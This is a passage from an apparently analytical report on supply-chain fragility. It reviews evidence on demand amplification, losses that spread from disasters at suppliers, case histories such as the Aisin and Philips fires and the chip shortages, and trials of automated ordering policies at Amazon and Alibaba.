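Their settings allow a rough estimate of what would happen if the most popular haulier failed. The 50 shippers send about 800 tons a day, and the 20 hauliers can carry 1,040. Even the largest haulier carries only about 70 tons, however many shippers want it. If it were the most popular and failed, the others could still carry about 970 tons, which is more than the shippers send. The market therefore looks more fragile than it is when many shippers choose the same haulier first, at least in the short run.

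The danger could grow if unpopular suppliers closed. The researchers mapped the matches in some runs, and in the most concentrated of these, four hauliers were nobody's first choice in the final week. They may still have carried loads that others turned away, but if four hauliers of average size shut down, capacity would fall to 832 tons. If a popular 70-ton haulier then failed, 762 tons of capacity would remain for 800 tons of freight.

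## Company data on demand swings and spreading disruptions

Companies have often lost suppliers, and their accounts show what happened to sales afterwards. Accounts also show whether a company's purchases swing more than its sales. The data in the main studies end by 2013, so they describe supply chains run by people and ordinary planning software.

### Do real companies amplify demand?

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) looked for amplification in whole American industries. It counted an industry as amplifying if the variance of the goods flowing into it exceeded the variance of its sales. Wholesale industries amplified, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Manufacturers also did not face much more volatile demand than retailers, although they would be expected to if swings grew steadily towards the factory.

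Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied the quarterly accounts of 4,297 listed American companies from 1974 to 2008. Accounts don't record purchase orders, so they used cost of goods sold to estimate demand, and added the change in inventory to that cost to estimate orders. By this measure, orders varied more than demand at 65% of the companies.

The variance of a company's orders exceeded the variance of its sales by 15.8% on average (a ratio of about 1.16) and by 6.7% at the median company. Sales here are the company's own, not purchases by the final customer.

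| Sector | Average excess of order variance over sales variance |
|---|---|
| Retail | −3.2% (not statistically different from zero) |
| Wholesale | 17.8% |
| Manufacturing | 19.6% |
| Mining, oil and gas | 10.0% |

Companies differ widely from these averages. Even among retailers, orders at general merchandise stores varied 27% less than sales, while orders at hardware and garden stores varied 16% more.

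### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from seasonal demand. Suppose a toy company's sales have a variance of 200, half from Christmas and half from surprises that affect only that company. The company builds up stock before Christmas, which reduces the seasonal variance of its orders to 50. It passes on every surprise, which adds 100, and its ordering errors add another 100, so its orders have a total variance of 250.

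In a group of 100 such companies, Christmas affects them all at once, so the seasonal variance of their combined total is 10,000 (100²) times that of one company. Their surprises and errors are independent and partly cancel out, so the variance from these is only 100 times as large.

| | Variance of sales | Variance of orders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| One company, without the season | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |
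| 100 companies together | 1,010,000 | 520,000 | 0.51 |
| 100 companies together, without the season | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2.00 |

The industry appears to halve the swings in demand, although every company in it amplifies them. Seasonal adjustment makes the amplification visible again.

Real data follow this pattern. According to Bray and Mendelson, 61 of the 75 industries that Cachon and colleagues studied amplify demand swings after seasonal adjustment, but only 39 do without it. When Bray and Mendelson grouped the companies in their own sample into broader and broader industries, average amplification fell from 15.8% for single companies to 5.5%, then 1.2%, and finally −1.7% for the broadest groups.

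Aggregation may not fully explain the difference in results. Bray and Mendelson still found average amplification of about 11% when they applied their own measure to the monthly industry data of Cachon and colleagues. One team had calculated variance from growth rates and the other from levels.

Which result matters more depends on how many customers the supplier has. A valve maker with one large customer is exposed to that customer's unexpected order changes and errors, while one with a hundred customers mostly sees seasonal swings in demand, which it can plan for.

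That second valve maker benefits because its customers make different errors. Suppose all 100 toy companies switched to the same agent, and it made errors of the usual size at all of them at once. The errors would then add up across companies, as the effects of Christmas do, and the industry's ratio would rise from 0.51 to about 1.50. Each company's own ratio would stay at 1.25, so none would see anything unusual in its accounts.

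### What quarterly accounts leave out

A warehouse that orders once a month sends its supplier very uneven weekly orders, but its quarterly purchases can look steady. *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail* examined weekly orders and sales for three product categories from one consumer goods manufacturer and found that combining products, locations and weeks hid amplification. This helps explain why Bray and Mendelson's average is far below the ratio of 2.12 in the earlier valve example, which tracked a single product every week.

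Company accounts also leave out orders that a buyer cancels before delivery, so studies based on them can't measure the duplicate ordering that theory predicts during shortages.

*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* matched 5,494 American buyers and suppliers between 1976 and 2009 and estimated that variability grows by 90% from buyer to supplier. This figure is larger than Bray and Mendelson's, but it compares swings at two different companies, whereas theirs compares one company's purchases with its own sales. A supplier also has other customers, so its buyer may not have caused all the extra variability.

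Bray and Mendelson also estimated that changes in demand with less than three months' notice accounted for 51% of the amplification, and changes with more than nine months' notice for 30%. Reactions to the latest figures therefore explain only part of the amplification. But late changes probably do the most harm, because suppliers have little time to respond.

These studies measure how common amplification is but don't identify its causes. A company's orders could swing because its buyers overreact, because its products suit large batches, or because it values steady stock more than steady production.

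### When a disaster hits a supplier

Natural disasters offer better evidence about cause, because where they strike doesn't depend on how companies manage purchasing. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) examines 41 American disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each did more than $1 billion of damage. The researchers could link suppliers with 2,051 customers because American accounting rules require listed companies to name any customer that provides more than 10% of their sales.

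The study compared the sales growth of companies whose supplier was in a disaster area with that of companies whose suppliers were not. A storm can also damage the customer or keep its shoppers away, so the study excluded supplier-customer pairs with headquarters within 300 miles of each other and controlled for damage to the customer's own sites. Disasters that struck a company's former or future suppliers had no effect, which suggests that the losses came through the supply relationship.

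A year after the disaster, customers' sales growth was about three percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. With the strictest controls, the estimate was 1.9 points. Average growth was about 10%. The suppliers in the study accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' cost of goods sold, but for every dollar of sales the suppliers lost, customers lost $2.40.

The customers' sales growth did not rebound in later quarters, as it would have if they had merely postponed the sales. Their market value fell by about 1%, which also suggests that the sales were lost.

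### Inputs that are hard to replace

Barrot and Sauvagnat used three signs that an input is hard to replace: the supplier's industry makes differentiated rather than standard goods, the supplier spends heavily on research, or it holds many patents. The figures below are changes in the customer's sales growth, in percentage points.

| Sign that an input is hard to replace | Supplier without it | Supplier with it |
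|---|---|---|
| Differentiated goods | −0.2 | −5.0 |
| High research spending | −1.8 | −3.9 |
| Many patents | −2.0 | −3.9 |

Disasters did not reduce the sales of hard-to-replace suppliers more than those of other suppliers, so the extra loss to customers arose further down the chain. The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, but only when the damaged supplier made something hard to replace. This matches the earlier example of a car maker that runs out of valves and stops buying seats.

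The evidence is strongest for differentiated goods. For research spending and patents, the gap of about two points is small compared with the margins of error. The study shows convincingly that losing a supplier reduces sales, because disasters strike more or less at random. It shows less conclusively that the specialised input explains the size of the loss, because companies do not end up with specialised suppliers at random.

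In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers argue that their results plausibly extend to other shocks to single companies, such as strikes. But they located each supplier by its headquarters, where the average supplier had only 60% of its staff. Some suppliers they counted as damaged may have had factories far from the disaster, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate.

### How far losses travelled in Japan

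American company accounts name only major customers. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, researchers used records from a credit-reporting company to follow losses much further along supply chains. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) combined sales figures for about 750,000 companies with lists of their suppliers and customers. They excluded companies headquartered in the four worst-hit prefectures and compared the rest with companies at least five links away from the disaster area.

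| Position in the supply chain | Direct link | Two links away | Four links away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of companies in the disaster area | −3.8 | −2.8 | −2.1 |
| Suppliers of companies in the disaster area | −3.1 | −2.1 | −1.0 |

These figures are again percentage-point changes in sales growth over the year after the earthquake. The groups had grown at similar rates the year before. When Carvalho and colleagues repeated the analysis with randomly drawn supply links, the effect almost disappeared.

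Power cuts alone do not explain this pattern, because losses also spread to companies in western Japan, where the electricity grid runs at a different frequency from the eastern grid and kept working normally. Among companies with a single site, which could not have had a second plant in the disaster area, the loss to direct customers and suppliers was smaller, at 2.3 points.

The effect on companies with suppliers in the affected areas was negative but not statistically significant in an earlier draft by Carvalho, Nirei and Saito. It became significant when they looked only at suppliers that went out of business. They also found that companies with trading partners in the affected areas tended to form new trading links, so at least some of them looked for replacements.

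Carvalho and colleagues used a model to estimate the disaster's effect on the whole economy. They estimate that it reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points, and that the reduction would have been less than half as large, 0.21 points, if no supply links had connected the disaster area to the rest of the country.

The model treats every input as equally easy to replace, whether it is a custom engine block or a standard bolt, so its results can't confirm Barrot and Sauvagnat's finding about specialised inputs. On that assumption, companies could substitute between suppliers to some extent over the year, but this is an average that could include a few parts nobody could replace.

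The damage from an earthquake also depends on where it hits. The four prefectures produced less than 5% of Japan's output, whereas the Tokai region is a hub for manufacturing supply chains. In the model, there is a more than 10% chance over 30 years of an earthquake there that would cut growth by up to 2.17 points. If agents sent more orders to such a hub because its suppliers were cheapest, the same earthquake would do more damage.

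### Lean stock and the price of protection

The disaster estimates combine companies with full warehouses and companies with nearly empty ones, so they do not show how much holding more stock would have helped. A natural test would compare companies that bought from the same damaged supplier but held different amounts of stock. Even then, companies that can easily replace the supplier may choose to hold less, which could make low stock look safer than it is.

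Evidence on whether holding less stock makes orders swing more is mixed. Bray and Mendelson found that retailers and wholesalers smoothed seasonal demand less after 1995, as they controlled stock more tightly and demand became less seasonal. A company that no longer builds up stock before Christmas passes more of the peak on to its suppliers, and an agent told to minimise stock would do the same. But when Bray and Mendelson sorted each company's quarters by opening stock, amplification was strongest in the quarters with the most stock (24%, compared with 12% to 14% in the others). Neither comparison isolates the effect of stock, because companies also change their stock in response to demand.

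The disaster data allow a rough estimate of what protection is worth to a cost-minimising company. In Barrot and Sauvagnat's sample, a supplier had a 1.7% chance of being in a disaster area in any quarter, or about once in 15 years. A car maker with annual sales of $1 billion and one hard-to-replace supplier would lose $50 million of sales if a disaster cut its sales by 5% for a year. At 20 cents of profit per dollar of sales, that is $10 million of lost profit, or an average of about $680,000 a year at that disaster rate.

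As with the backup foundry earlier, an agent minimising expected cost would reject a backup supplier that cost $1 million a year, even if the backup prevented the whole loss. The backup would save money on average only if fires, strikes and bankruptcies raised the chance of losing the main supplier above one in ten per year.

### Before and after automation

A comparison of two periods is the closest these studies come to testing automation. Among 492 companies with long enough records, Bray and Mendelson found that average amplification fell by a third from 1974–1994 to 1995–2008. The part due to changes with less than three months' notice fell by 41%. They chose 1995 because economists date the start of the information age to that year.

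This fits the idea that better software steadies orders, but the analysis compares years, not companies with and without automated purchasing. Other changes in the mid-1990s could have caused the same fall. Cachon and colleagues, by contrast, found that amplification in their industry data was mostly stable over time.

From 2000, the construction machinery maker Caterpillar shared sales data and order forecasts with suppliers, and it later promised not to change an order for three months after placing it. Bray and Mendelson estimate that its non-seasonal amplification fell from about 80% of the variance of its sales before 2000 to about 3% afterwards. Software may have contributed to this fall, but the promise not to change orders may have too.

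To test procurement agents directly, researchers would need to know when each company automated its purchasing and what it ordered each week, product by product. If companies adopted agents at different times, they could compare early adopters with similar companies that had not yet switched. Researchers would also need the total orders at shared suppliers to detect errors common to many buyers.

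Such a study could measure order swings within a year or two, but measuring losses from failed suppliers would take much longer. At the disaster rate in Barrot and Sauvagnat's sample, 100 companies with one critical supplier each would experience only about 14 supplier disasters in two years. With so few, it would be hard to detect a three-point change in sales growth, let alone a difference between companies with and without agents.

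## Case histories of disruptions in low-cost supply chains

Company data show that losing a supplier reduces sales on average, but not how a particular purchasing decision led to a stopped production line. Case histories can trace those steps. People chose the suppliers and set the ordering rules in all the cases below, so any statement about what a procurement agent would have done is an inference.

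### The brake valve that stopped Toyota

On 1 February 1997, a fire destroyed the lines where the parts maker Aisin Seiki made a brake valve for nearly every Toyota. The valve was about the size of a cigarette packet and cost between 770 and 1,400 yen. In *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997) reconstructed what happened next by interviewing managers at Toyota, Aisin and four other suppliers that March.

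Toyota had been adding second suppliers for other parts to guard against this kind of interruption, but made an exception for Aisin because of Aisin's record on cost, quality and delivery. Aisin made all the valves in one plant, on specialised machines that kept the price low. Nishiguchi and Beaudet put the stock of valves at two or three days' supply. Reitman (1997), in *Toyota Motor Shows Its Mettle After Fire Destroys Parts Plant*, reported that most Toyota plants kept only four hours' worth. The estimates may differ because Reitman's leaves out valves held elsewhere in the chain.

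On Monday Toyota announced that it would close 20 of its 30 assembly lines. By Tuesday almost all 30 had stopped, as had work at hundreds of suppliers. The first plants reopened on Thursday, although replacing Aisin's machines could have taken months. By the following Monday Toyota was making 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, compared with a planned 15,500.

Other companies made the recovery possible. Aisin set up an emergency unit while the fire was still burning and began faxing its drawings to volunteers the next day. Sixty-two companies agreed to make valves on general-purpose machines, and about 150 more helped, many by finding tools and machinery. Koritsu Sangyo, an Aisin supplier with 320 employees, had a prototype ready on Monday and was producing in volume on Tuesday. Nobody had agreed a price, but Aisin later repaid the direct costs, and Toyota gave its main suppliers more than 15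 billion yen in total.

Toyota lost production of about 70,000 vehicles but said it made up most of them through overtime. Nishiguchi and Beaudet estimated the final loss at 20 to 30 billion yen.

Single sourcing allowed one fire to cut off the whole supply, and low stock made the lines stop within days. Swings in orders did not contribute. The experiences of Aisin's other customers suggest that stock mattered. Mitsubishi had about two days' supply and closed some lines, while Isuzu, with five days' supply, and Suzuki, with 34, kept running. But Isuzu and Suzuki could also switch production to models that used a different valve.

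Holding more valves would have cost little compared with the loss from the fire. If holding stock costs 20% of its value a year, five more days' supply for all Aisin's customers would have cost at most 46 million yen a year. If that stock had prevented even half of a 20-billion-yen loss, it would have paid for itself with one such fire every 220 years. But if the parts in a car cost 1 million yen, five more days' supply of every part would have cost Toyota 15.5 billion yen a year, and would have paid for itself only if such fires happened more than once a year.

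A procurement agent told to minimise unit price would probably have chosen Aisin too, and one given a target for days of stock would have kept as few valves as Toyota did. An agent that included the cost of a stopped production line would have treated a cheap valve from a single supplier differently from an engine.

### Did close partnerships speed the recovery?

Nishiguchi and Beaudet argue that just-in-time production helped Toyota recover. With so little stock, small faults stop work every day, so companies get used to solving them quickly and together. None of the companies Nishiguchi and Beaudet interviewed was considering giving up just-in-time.

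The study does not compare this network with a looser one, and all its interviewees belonged to the successful effort. The best evidence for the argument is Koritsu Sangyo's speed. The company had worked with Aisin for decades and sent it junior executives for training, so it needed little explanation of the drawings. A buyer that moved its orders every quarter to save 1% would not have had a supplier that knew its work this well.

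Self-interest also played a part, since most suppliers were losing millions of yen each day that Toyota's production was stopped, and they wanted its future business. An agent minimising a supplier's costs might therefore have joined in if its time horizon was long enough and its guardrails allowed work without an agreed price. Toyota staff had to order machines without proper invoices, which a purchasing system would normally block.

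An agent working for Toyota might have damaged the effort in a different way, by pressing Aisin to serve Toyota before Mitsubishi. Toyota could have done this, since it owned about a fifth of Aisin and bought most of its output, but it chose not to. An agent scored on that week's costs would have had a strong incentive to do it.

### One fire, two phone makers

On 17 March 2000, lightning started a fire at a Philips chip plant in New Mexico. Staff put it out within ten minutes, but smoke and water contaminated millions of chips. Nokia and Ericsson together took 40% of the plant's shipments. *Managing Risk to Avoid Supply-Chain Breakdown* (Chopra and Sodhi, 2004) reports that Ericsson had a single-sourcing policy, whereas Nokia used several suppliers.

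*The Spider's Strategy* (Mukherjee, 2008) gives a day-by-day account based on interviews at Nokia. Before Philips had called its customers, a Nokia planner noticed that a routine piece of information from Philips was missing. On 20 March Philips told its customers that the disruption would last about a week. Nokia's head of component purchasing had once worked for a chip company and expected the disruption to last longer. Nokia began checking on the five affected parts every day instead of every week.

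On 31 March Philips admitted that it needed more time, and the plant stayed out of operation for six weeks. Nokia's managers, up to the chief executive, pressed Philips to rearrange production at its other factories. Nokia's engineers redesigned some chips so that other plants could make them, and two existing suppliers responded within five days.

Ericsson received the same call and believed it. In a teaching case, Walker and Wilson report that the technician who took the message did not tell any supervisor until early April. By then Ericsson had few options, because chip plants everywhere were at capacity from the electronics boom.

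Chopra and Sodhi estimate that Ericsson lost $400 million in sales. Ericsson's own history, *The problem with mobile phones*, gives an estimated shortfall of 7 million phones and a loss of 24 billion kronor for the phone division in 2000, half of it restructuring costs. The fire did not cause all of that loss. According to CNNfn's *Ericsson investors hang up* (2000), in July 2000 Ericsson also blamed its mix of products, and its president admitted that it had been slow to follow customers towards cheaper phones.

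Single sourcing left Ericsson without a ready alternative supplier, and slow communication used up the days in which it could have found one. Nokia's several suppliers did not fully protect it, since it still had to redesign some of the chips. Nokia's success would also have been hard for every customer to copy, because plants were already full and some of the capacity it secured must have been taken from other buyers.

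A price-minimising agent would probably have followed Ericsson's policy before the fire. After the fire, software could have done better than the technician, because it can report a missed delivery immediately. But it might also have recorded Philips's new delivery date and waited, whereas Nokia's purchasing manager doubted the estimate. In any case, an ordering agent could not have redesigned a chip or persuaded a supplier's chief executive.

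*The Development of Supply Chain Risk Management Over Time* (Norrman and Wieland, 2020) reports that Ericsson now pays for protection by using two contract manufacturers and three manufacturing sites of its own, although one of each could handle the volume. It also found that the company's attention to risk faded between 2002 and 2007, when incidents were few and key people retired. A rule written into a procurement agent would remain after such retirements, but an agent that kept re-estimating risk from those quiet years would not preserve the lesson any better than Ericsson did.

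### Infant formula at the lowest net price

More than half of the infant formula sold in the United States goes to families in WIC, a federal nutrition programme for low-income mothers and young children. Since 1989, federal law has generally required each state to give an exclusive contract to the manufacturer that bids the lowest net price, according to *WIC Infant Formula* (2025), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. The net price is the wholesale price minus a rebate to the state, so a manufacturer that charges $18 a can and returns $15 would beat one that charges $16 and returns $12.

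The rebates came to about $1.6 billion in 2023 and paid for roughly a fifth of the programme's participants. The contracts also concentrate the market. According to FERN's *FTC: Single-source WIC contracts may make infant formula market more fragile*, the US competition regulator found that the winner of a state's contract gets 84% of that state's formula market on average, because the contract also increases its sales to families outside the programme.

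The National Academies' *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response* recounts that a former employee reported concerns about Abbott's infant formula plant in Sturgis, Michigan, to the FDA in September 2021. In February 2022, after inspectors found harmful bacteria there, Abbott closed the plant for about four months. The pandemic had already strained formula supplies, and the resulting shortage affected more than a third of parents with infants.

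WIC benefits normally covered only the contract brand of formula, so when that brand was out of stock, families could not use their benefits to buy another. The government temporarily waived this restriction and let some foreign makers sell in the United States, and Congress suspended tariffs on formula.

Extra stock would have helped for a while but was unlikely to last four months, so the main weakness was concentrated supply. It is less certain how much the contracts worsened the shortage. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that they prolonged it by leaving only three large producers. GAO measured the contracts' effects on prices and market shares, but those measurements cannot show how the shortage would have unfolded with more suppliers.

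Using several manufacturers would also cost money, because GAO expects that they would offer smaller rebates without an exclusive contract. A 10% drop in rebates would be $160 million a year, enough to support about 130,000 participants based on recent figures. If a shortage like the one in 2022 happened once every thirty years, the extra suppliers would have to prevent $4.8 billion of harm each time to justify the expense.

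A procurement agent would not have changed the choice of supplier, because the law already requires states to minimise net price. During the formula shortage, an agent with a guardrail that allowed only the contract brand would have kept refusing substitutes until someone changed the limit. Abbott still held the contracts for milk-based formula in 36 states and Washington, DC, in August 2024, after the shortage.

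### Car makers at the back of the queue

By the usual account, the car-chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 began when car makers cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020, as showrooms closed. Chip makers gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics, so when car sales recovered later that year, car makers had to wait behind other customers.

A simple order-up-to rule can produce the same gap. Suppose a plant uses 1,000 chips a week and waits twenty weeks for delivery, so its target is 20,000. Demand then halves for eight weeks before returning to normal. If the agent treats the slump as lasting, it cuts the target to 10,000 and orders nothing during the slump, because it already has too many chips on order.

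| Weeks | Chips needed per week | Chips delivered per week | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 500 | 1,000 | 4,000 in stock |
| 9–20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 in stock |
| 21–24 | 1,000 | 0 | Nothing in stock |
| 25–28 | 1,000 | 0 | 4,000 short |

The plant runs out of chips sixteen weeks after demand recovers, although no supplier has failed. In week 9 the agent orders 5,000 chips to catch up. If the chip maker has promised its spare capacity to another customer and can deliver only 1,000 a week, the plant never gets the missing 4,000.

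Chip makers had little capacity to spare. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need* reported that demand was 17% higher than in 2019. The department also reported that chip plants ran at more than 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021. Leonhardt (2022), in *Chip armageddon reveals how terrifyingly fragile the U.S. supply chain actually is*, reports that typical chip stocks fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021, and that the shortage cost the world's car industry about $210 billion in revenue that year.

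The car makers lost their place in the queue because their orders swung, and low stock left them little time to regain it. Forty days' supply would have covered the four missing weeks in the example. A second supplier would have helped less, since the whole chip industry was short of capacity. Higher demand from other buyers would probably have caused some shortage even if no car maker had cancelled an order.

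The evidence on over-ordering is mixed. The theory of rationing predicts that buyers who fear a shortage will place duplicate orders. However, the Commerce Department found no evidence of hoarding, according to investingLive's *US Commerce Dept looks at what is behind the chip shortage* (2022). Stocks of less than five days also suggest that most buyers were not hoarding chips. But unfilled duplicate orders would not show up in those stocks, so buyers could still have over-ordered.

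Unless cancelling carried a charge, an agent minimising its own company's costs would probably have cancelled orders sooner than people did, and across thousands of parts at once. Once chips became scarce, it would have had reason to place duplicate orders. The car makers' accounts put no value on a place in the queue, so an agent using those accounts would have given it up without counting that as a loss.

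### Two halves of one chip maker

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips that car makers use in large numbers. Its silicon wafers came largely from Europe, and much of the cutting, packaging and testing took place in Dongguan, in southern China. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from the Dongguan plant.

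In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government intervened in the management of the chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports of the company's chips, and Nexperia then stopped sending wafers to its plant in Dongguan. The two halves of the company had been each other's main partners. A car maker that bought Nexperia chips through two distributors would still have depended on a single source.

Supply took most of a year to improve. In July 2026, Nexperia was offering customers more capacity every week after months of scarcity, according to the German news report *Nexperia fährt Chip-Produktion wieder hoch* (2026). In August, its Chinese business said it had rebuilt a domestic wafer supply after 330 days of disruption, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026).

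Nexperia's Chinese and European supply chains may not rejoin, and *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) describes the prospect of their becoming increasingly separate. In November, Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a competing chip supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). The $2 billion is Nexperia's claim and does not measure car makers' losses.

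Customers were vulnerable because they depended on one supplier whose production spanned two countries in dispute. Those with less stock ran short sooner. A year-long interruption would exhaust most stocks, but such chips are cheap enough to store for months. If a plant uses 100,000 a week at five cents each, half a year's supply costs $130,000 to buy and, at 20% of its value, $26,000 a year to hold.

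An agent told to minimise unit price would probably have bought from Nexperia if it was cheapest, and could not have predicted a dispute between governments from Nexperia's delivery records. An agent told to minimise days of stock would have rejected the $26,000. Once deliveries stopped, agents at many car makers would probably have approached the same few alternative suppliers within hours, but each company's engineers would still have had to approve the replacement.

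### How Germany managed without Russian gas

Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia in 2021. Russia cut deliveries through the main pipeline in June 2022 and stopped them completely at the end of August. Industry leaders had warned of collapse, and studies had predicted that output would fall by as much as 12%. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) found that national output shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated.

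Germany imported more gas from elsewhere and cut its gas use by about 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but Moll and colleagues found no substantial cascade to the companies that bought from them, some of which could import the products instead. Moll and colleagues were evaluating their own forecast that the loss would be manageable, but the figures for output and gas use do not depend on their model.

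Their explanation is that even a very limited ability to replace an input greatly reduces the damage. Economists measure this ability by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.05, a 10% rise in the relative price of gas leads companies to use only about 0.5% less gas for each unit of other inputs. Suppose gas accounts for 1% of production costs and everything else stays available. A standard formula then gives:

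output = (0.01 × gas^k + 0.99)^(1/k), where k = 1 − 1/σ

Gas and output are shares of their normal levels, so gas is 0.8 after a 20% cut.

| Elasticity (σ) | Fall in output after a 20% cut in gas |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 12.1% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.7% |

Moll and colleagues give the figures for σ = 0 and σ = 0.05, and the 1% cost share reproduces the figure for 0.05. The other two rows show how sensitive the results are to a small difference in σ.

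On the Monday after the Aisin fire, Toyota's elasticity of substitution (σ) for brake valves was practically zero. A week later, other companies were making them. Stock is valuable partly because it gives companies time to find substitutes, and Germany had both stored gas and several months' notice before the winter. Norwegian gas could also be used in place of Russian gas, whereas a replacement brake valve has to fit the car. The German case is therefore good evidence against assuming that every lost input stops production, but it provides little evidence about the first days after the loss of a custom part.

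Cost-minimising agents could have helped in Germany. As gas became more expensive, they would have bought less of it and looked for imports, which is how the economy adjusted. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, stresses that this adjustment depended on good policy that preserved price signals. If the government had held the price of gas down, the agents would have had no reason to save it. Hassan also notes that the shock may have been severe for the chemical company BASF even though it was not for the whole economy.

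### The chains that never made the news

People wrote about these disruptions because something went badly wrong or because somebody handled them unusually well. A company that saved money for thirty years by using one supplier and never had a fire does not become a case history.

Case histories of disruptions are easy to misread because they leave out the companies that had none. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies use one supplier for a critical part and 100 use two, and that 2% of each group suffer a serious stoppage. Eighteen of the twenty stoppages will be at companies with a single supplier. Single sourcing made no difference to the stoppage rate in this example, but someone who read only those twenty case histories might blame it. Assessing single sourcing would also require knowing how many companies in each group had no stoppage and how much they saved.

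Successful recoveries also go unrecorded. Mukherjee points out that neither Nokia's nor Philips's annual report for 2000 mentioned the fire. Nokia's head of operations told him the company had managed many such problems and regarded this one as "business as usual". Without Ericsson's losses, few people outside the industry would have heard of the fire.

These cases show that the lack of a cheap part can halt production of an expensive product, and that a sensible cut in orders can cause a shortage months later. They also show people doing things that ordering agents usually have no authority to do, such as sharing drawings with a rival's supplier or starting work before anyone has agreed to pay. A single case cannot show how often an agent would have done better.

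## Automated purchasing in use

Large online retailers already let software set order quantities, and several have published trials. Unlike the beer game, these trials took place in real warehouses with real customers. But they measured ordinary trading, so they are better evidence about cost than about fragility.

### Amazon's buying policy

Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, describe a trained policy that Amazon tested on part of its range. Each week the policy decides how many units of a product to buy. It does not choose the supplier or negotiate the price. Its objective is cash flow, added up over time:

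cash flow = selling price × units sold − purchase cost × units ordered

Cash received later counts for slightly less than cash received today, so slow-moving stock lowers the score even without a storage charge. Running out of stock lowers the score only by the profit on the missed sales.

The researchers trained the policy on two years of records. They assumed that demand, prices and delivery times did not depend on what Amazon ordered, which let them replay those weeks with different orders. Sales figures understate demand when a product sells out, but an online shop can still count visits to the product's page. If 600 people view a product while it is in stock and 60 buy it, and another 400 view it after it sells out, the estimated demand is 10% of all 1,000 views, or 100 units. This correction guards against the spiral of falling stock and falling sales described earlier.

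In a 26-week trial, Amazon randomly assigned 10,000 products either to the policy or to its existing newsvendor-style software. The policy held about 12% less stock, and revenue did not change significantly.

The policy had learned in a simulation where suppliers always delivered in full. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023) removed that assumption in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*. They used purchase orders for 250,000 products to model how much of each order arrives and when, and trained a new policy with partial deliveries included. They then ran two more randomised trials, each covering thousands of products for several months. The table compares each policy with the existing software.

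| | Trained with full deliveries | Trained with partial deliveries, first trial | Trained with partial deliveries, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | no significant change |
| Sales | no significant change | +3.4% | +1.8% |
| Score on the objective | no significant change | +3.5% | +2.7% |

The first column shows the 2022 trial again, with a slightly different estimate of the fall in stock. The objective was essentially the same in all three trials, yet the first policy cut stock and the later ones added to it. The comparison is inexact because the trials covered different periods, but it suggests that an agent's stock depends heavily on how reliable its suppliers were during training. It also suggests that a profit-seeking agent will pay for extra stock if it has learned that deliveries fall short.

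The 31% rise in units ordered is harder to interpret because sales did not rise with it. Suppliers may have left much of the extra quantity undelivered. If so, their orders grew by nearly a third without matching growth in customer demand.

None of these results measures resilience. The published figures are averages, which don't show how much orders varied or what happened in the worst weeks. The records used in both simulations end by February 2020, just before the pandemic. A partial delivery is also much milder than the loss of a supplier. Amazon has published little about spending limits or how often employees change the policy's orders.

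Later work has extended the method. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024) deals with products that compete for limited capacity. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to dual sourcing, where the policy divides each purchase between two suppliers, and finds that it matches or beats standard rules in simulation. But simulated gains may shrink in practice. *Contextual Bandits for Evaluating and Improving Inventory Control Policies* (2023) reports "observable gaps between the simulation and reality" when companies try such policies on real orders.

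### A million ordering decisions at Alibaba

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepStock* that since October 2025 a single trained policy has managed replenishment for every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its shopping platform. The policy covers more than 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses, or over a million product-warehouse combinations.

The policy's objective combines the share of days that end with a product out of stock and the average time a unit stays in the warehouse. In one set of tests, cutting the out-of-stock share by one percentage point counted about as much as cutting the average storage time by two days. Alibaba leaves a direct shortage cost out of the objective because it finds that cost hard to estimate.

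The policy's neural network sets a target, and an order-up-to rule uses it to calculate the order. The rule automatically subtracts goods already on order, so the policy accounts for them from the start, which beer game players and language models tend not to do correctly. Xie and colleagues note that the network could in principle learn to undo this subtraction, but the rule makes large orders less likely when plenty of stock is already coming.

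In a first trial in July 2024, the policy managed purchasing for a tenth of Alibaba's imported products. Compared with the rest, their out-of-stock rate fell by 0.83 percentage points and their stock turned over 9.5 days faster. Alibaba had picked these products because they had stock problems, so some of them might have improved anyway. The broader launch in April 2025 is a better guide. Stock turned over one day faster for imported products and two days faster for domestic ones, with no clear change in shortages. The launch was compared with a simulation of Alibaba's older software, not with human buyers.

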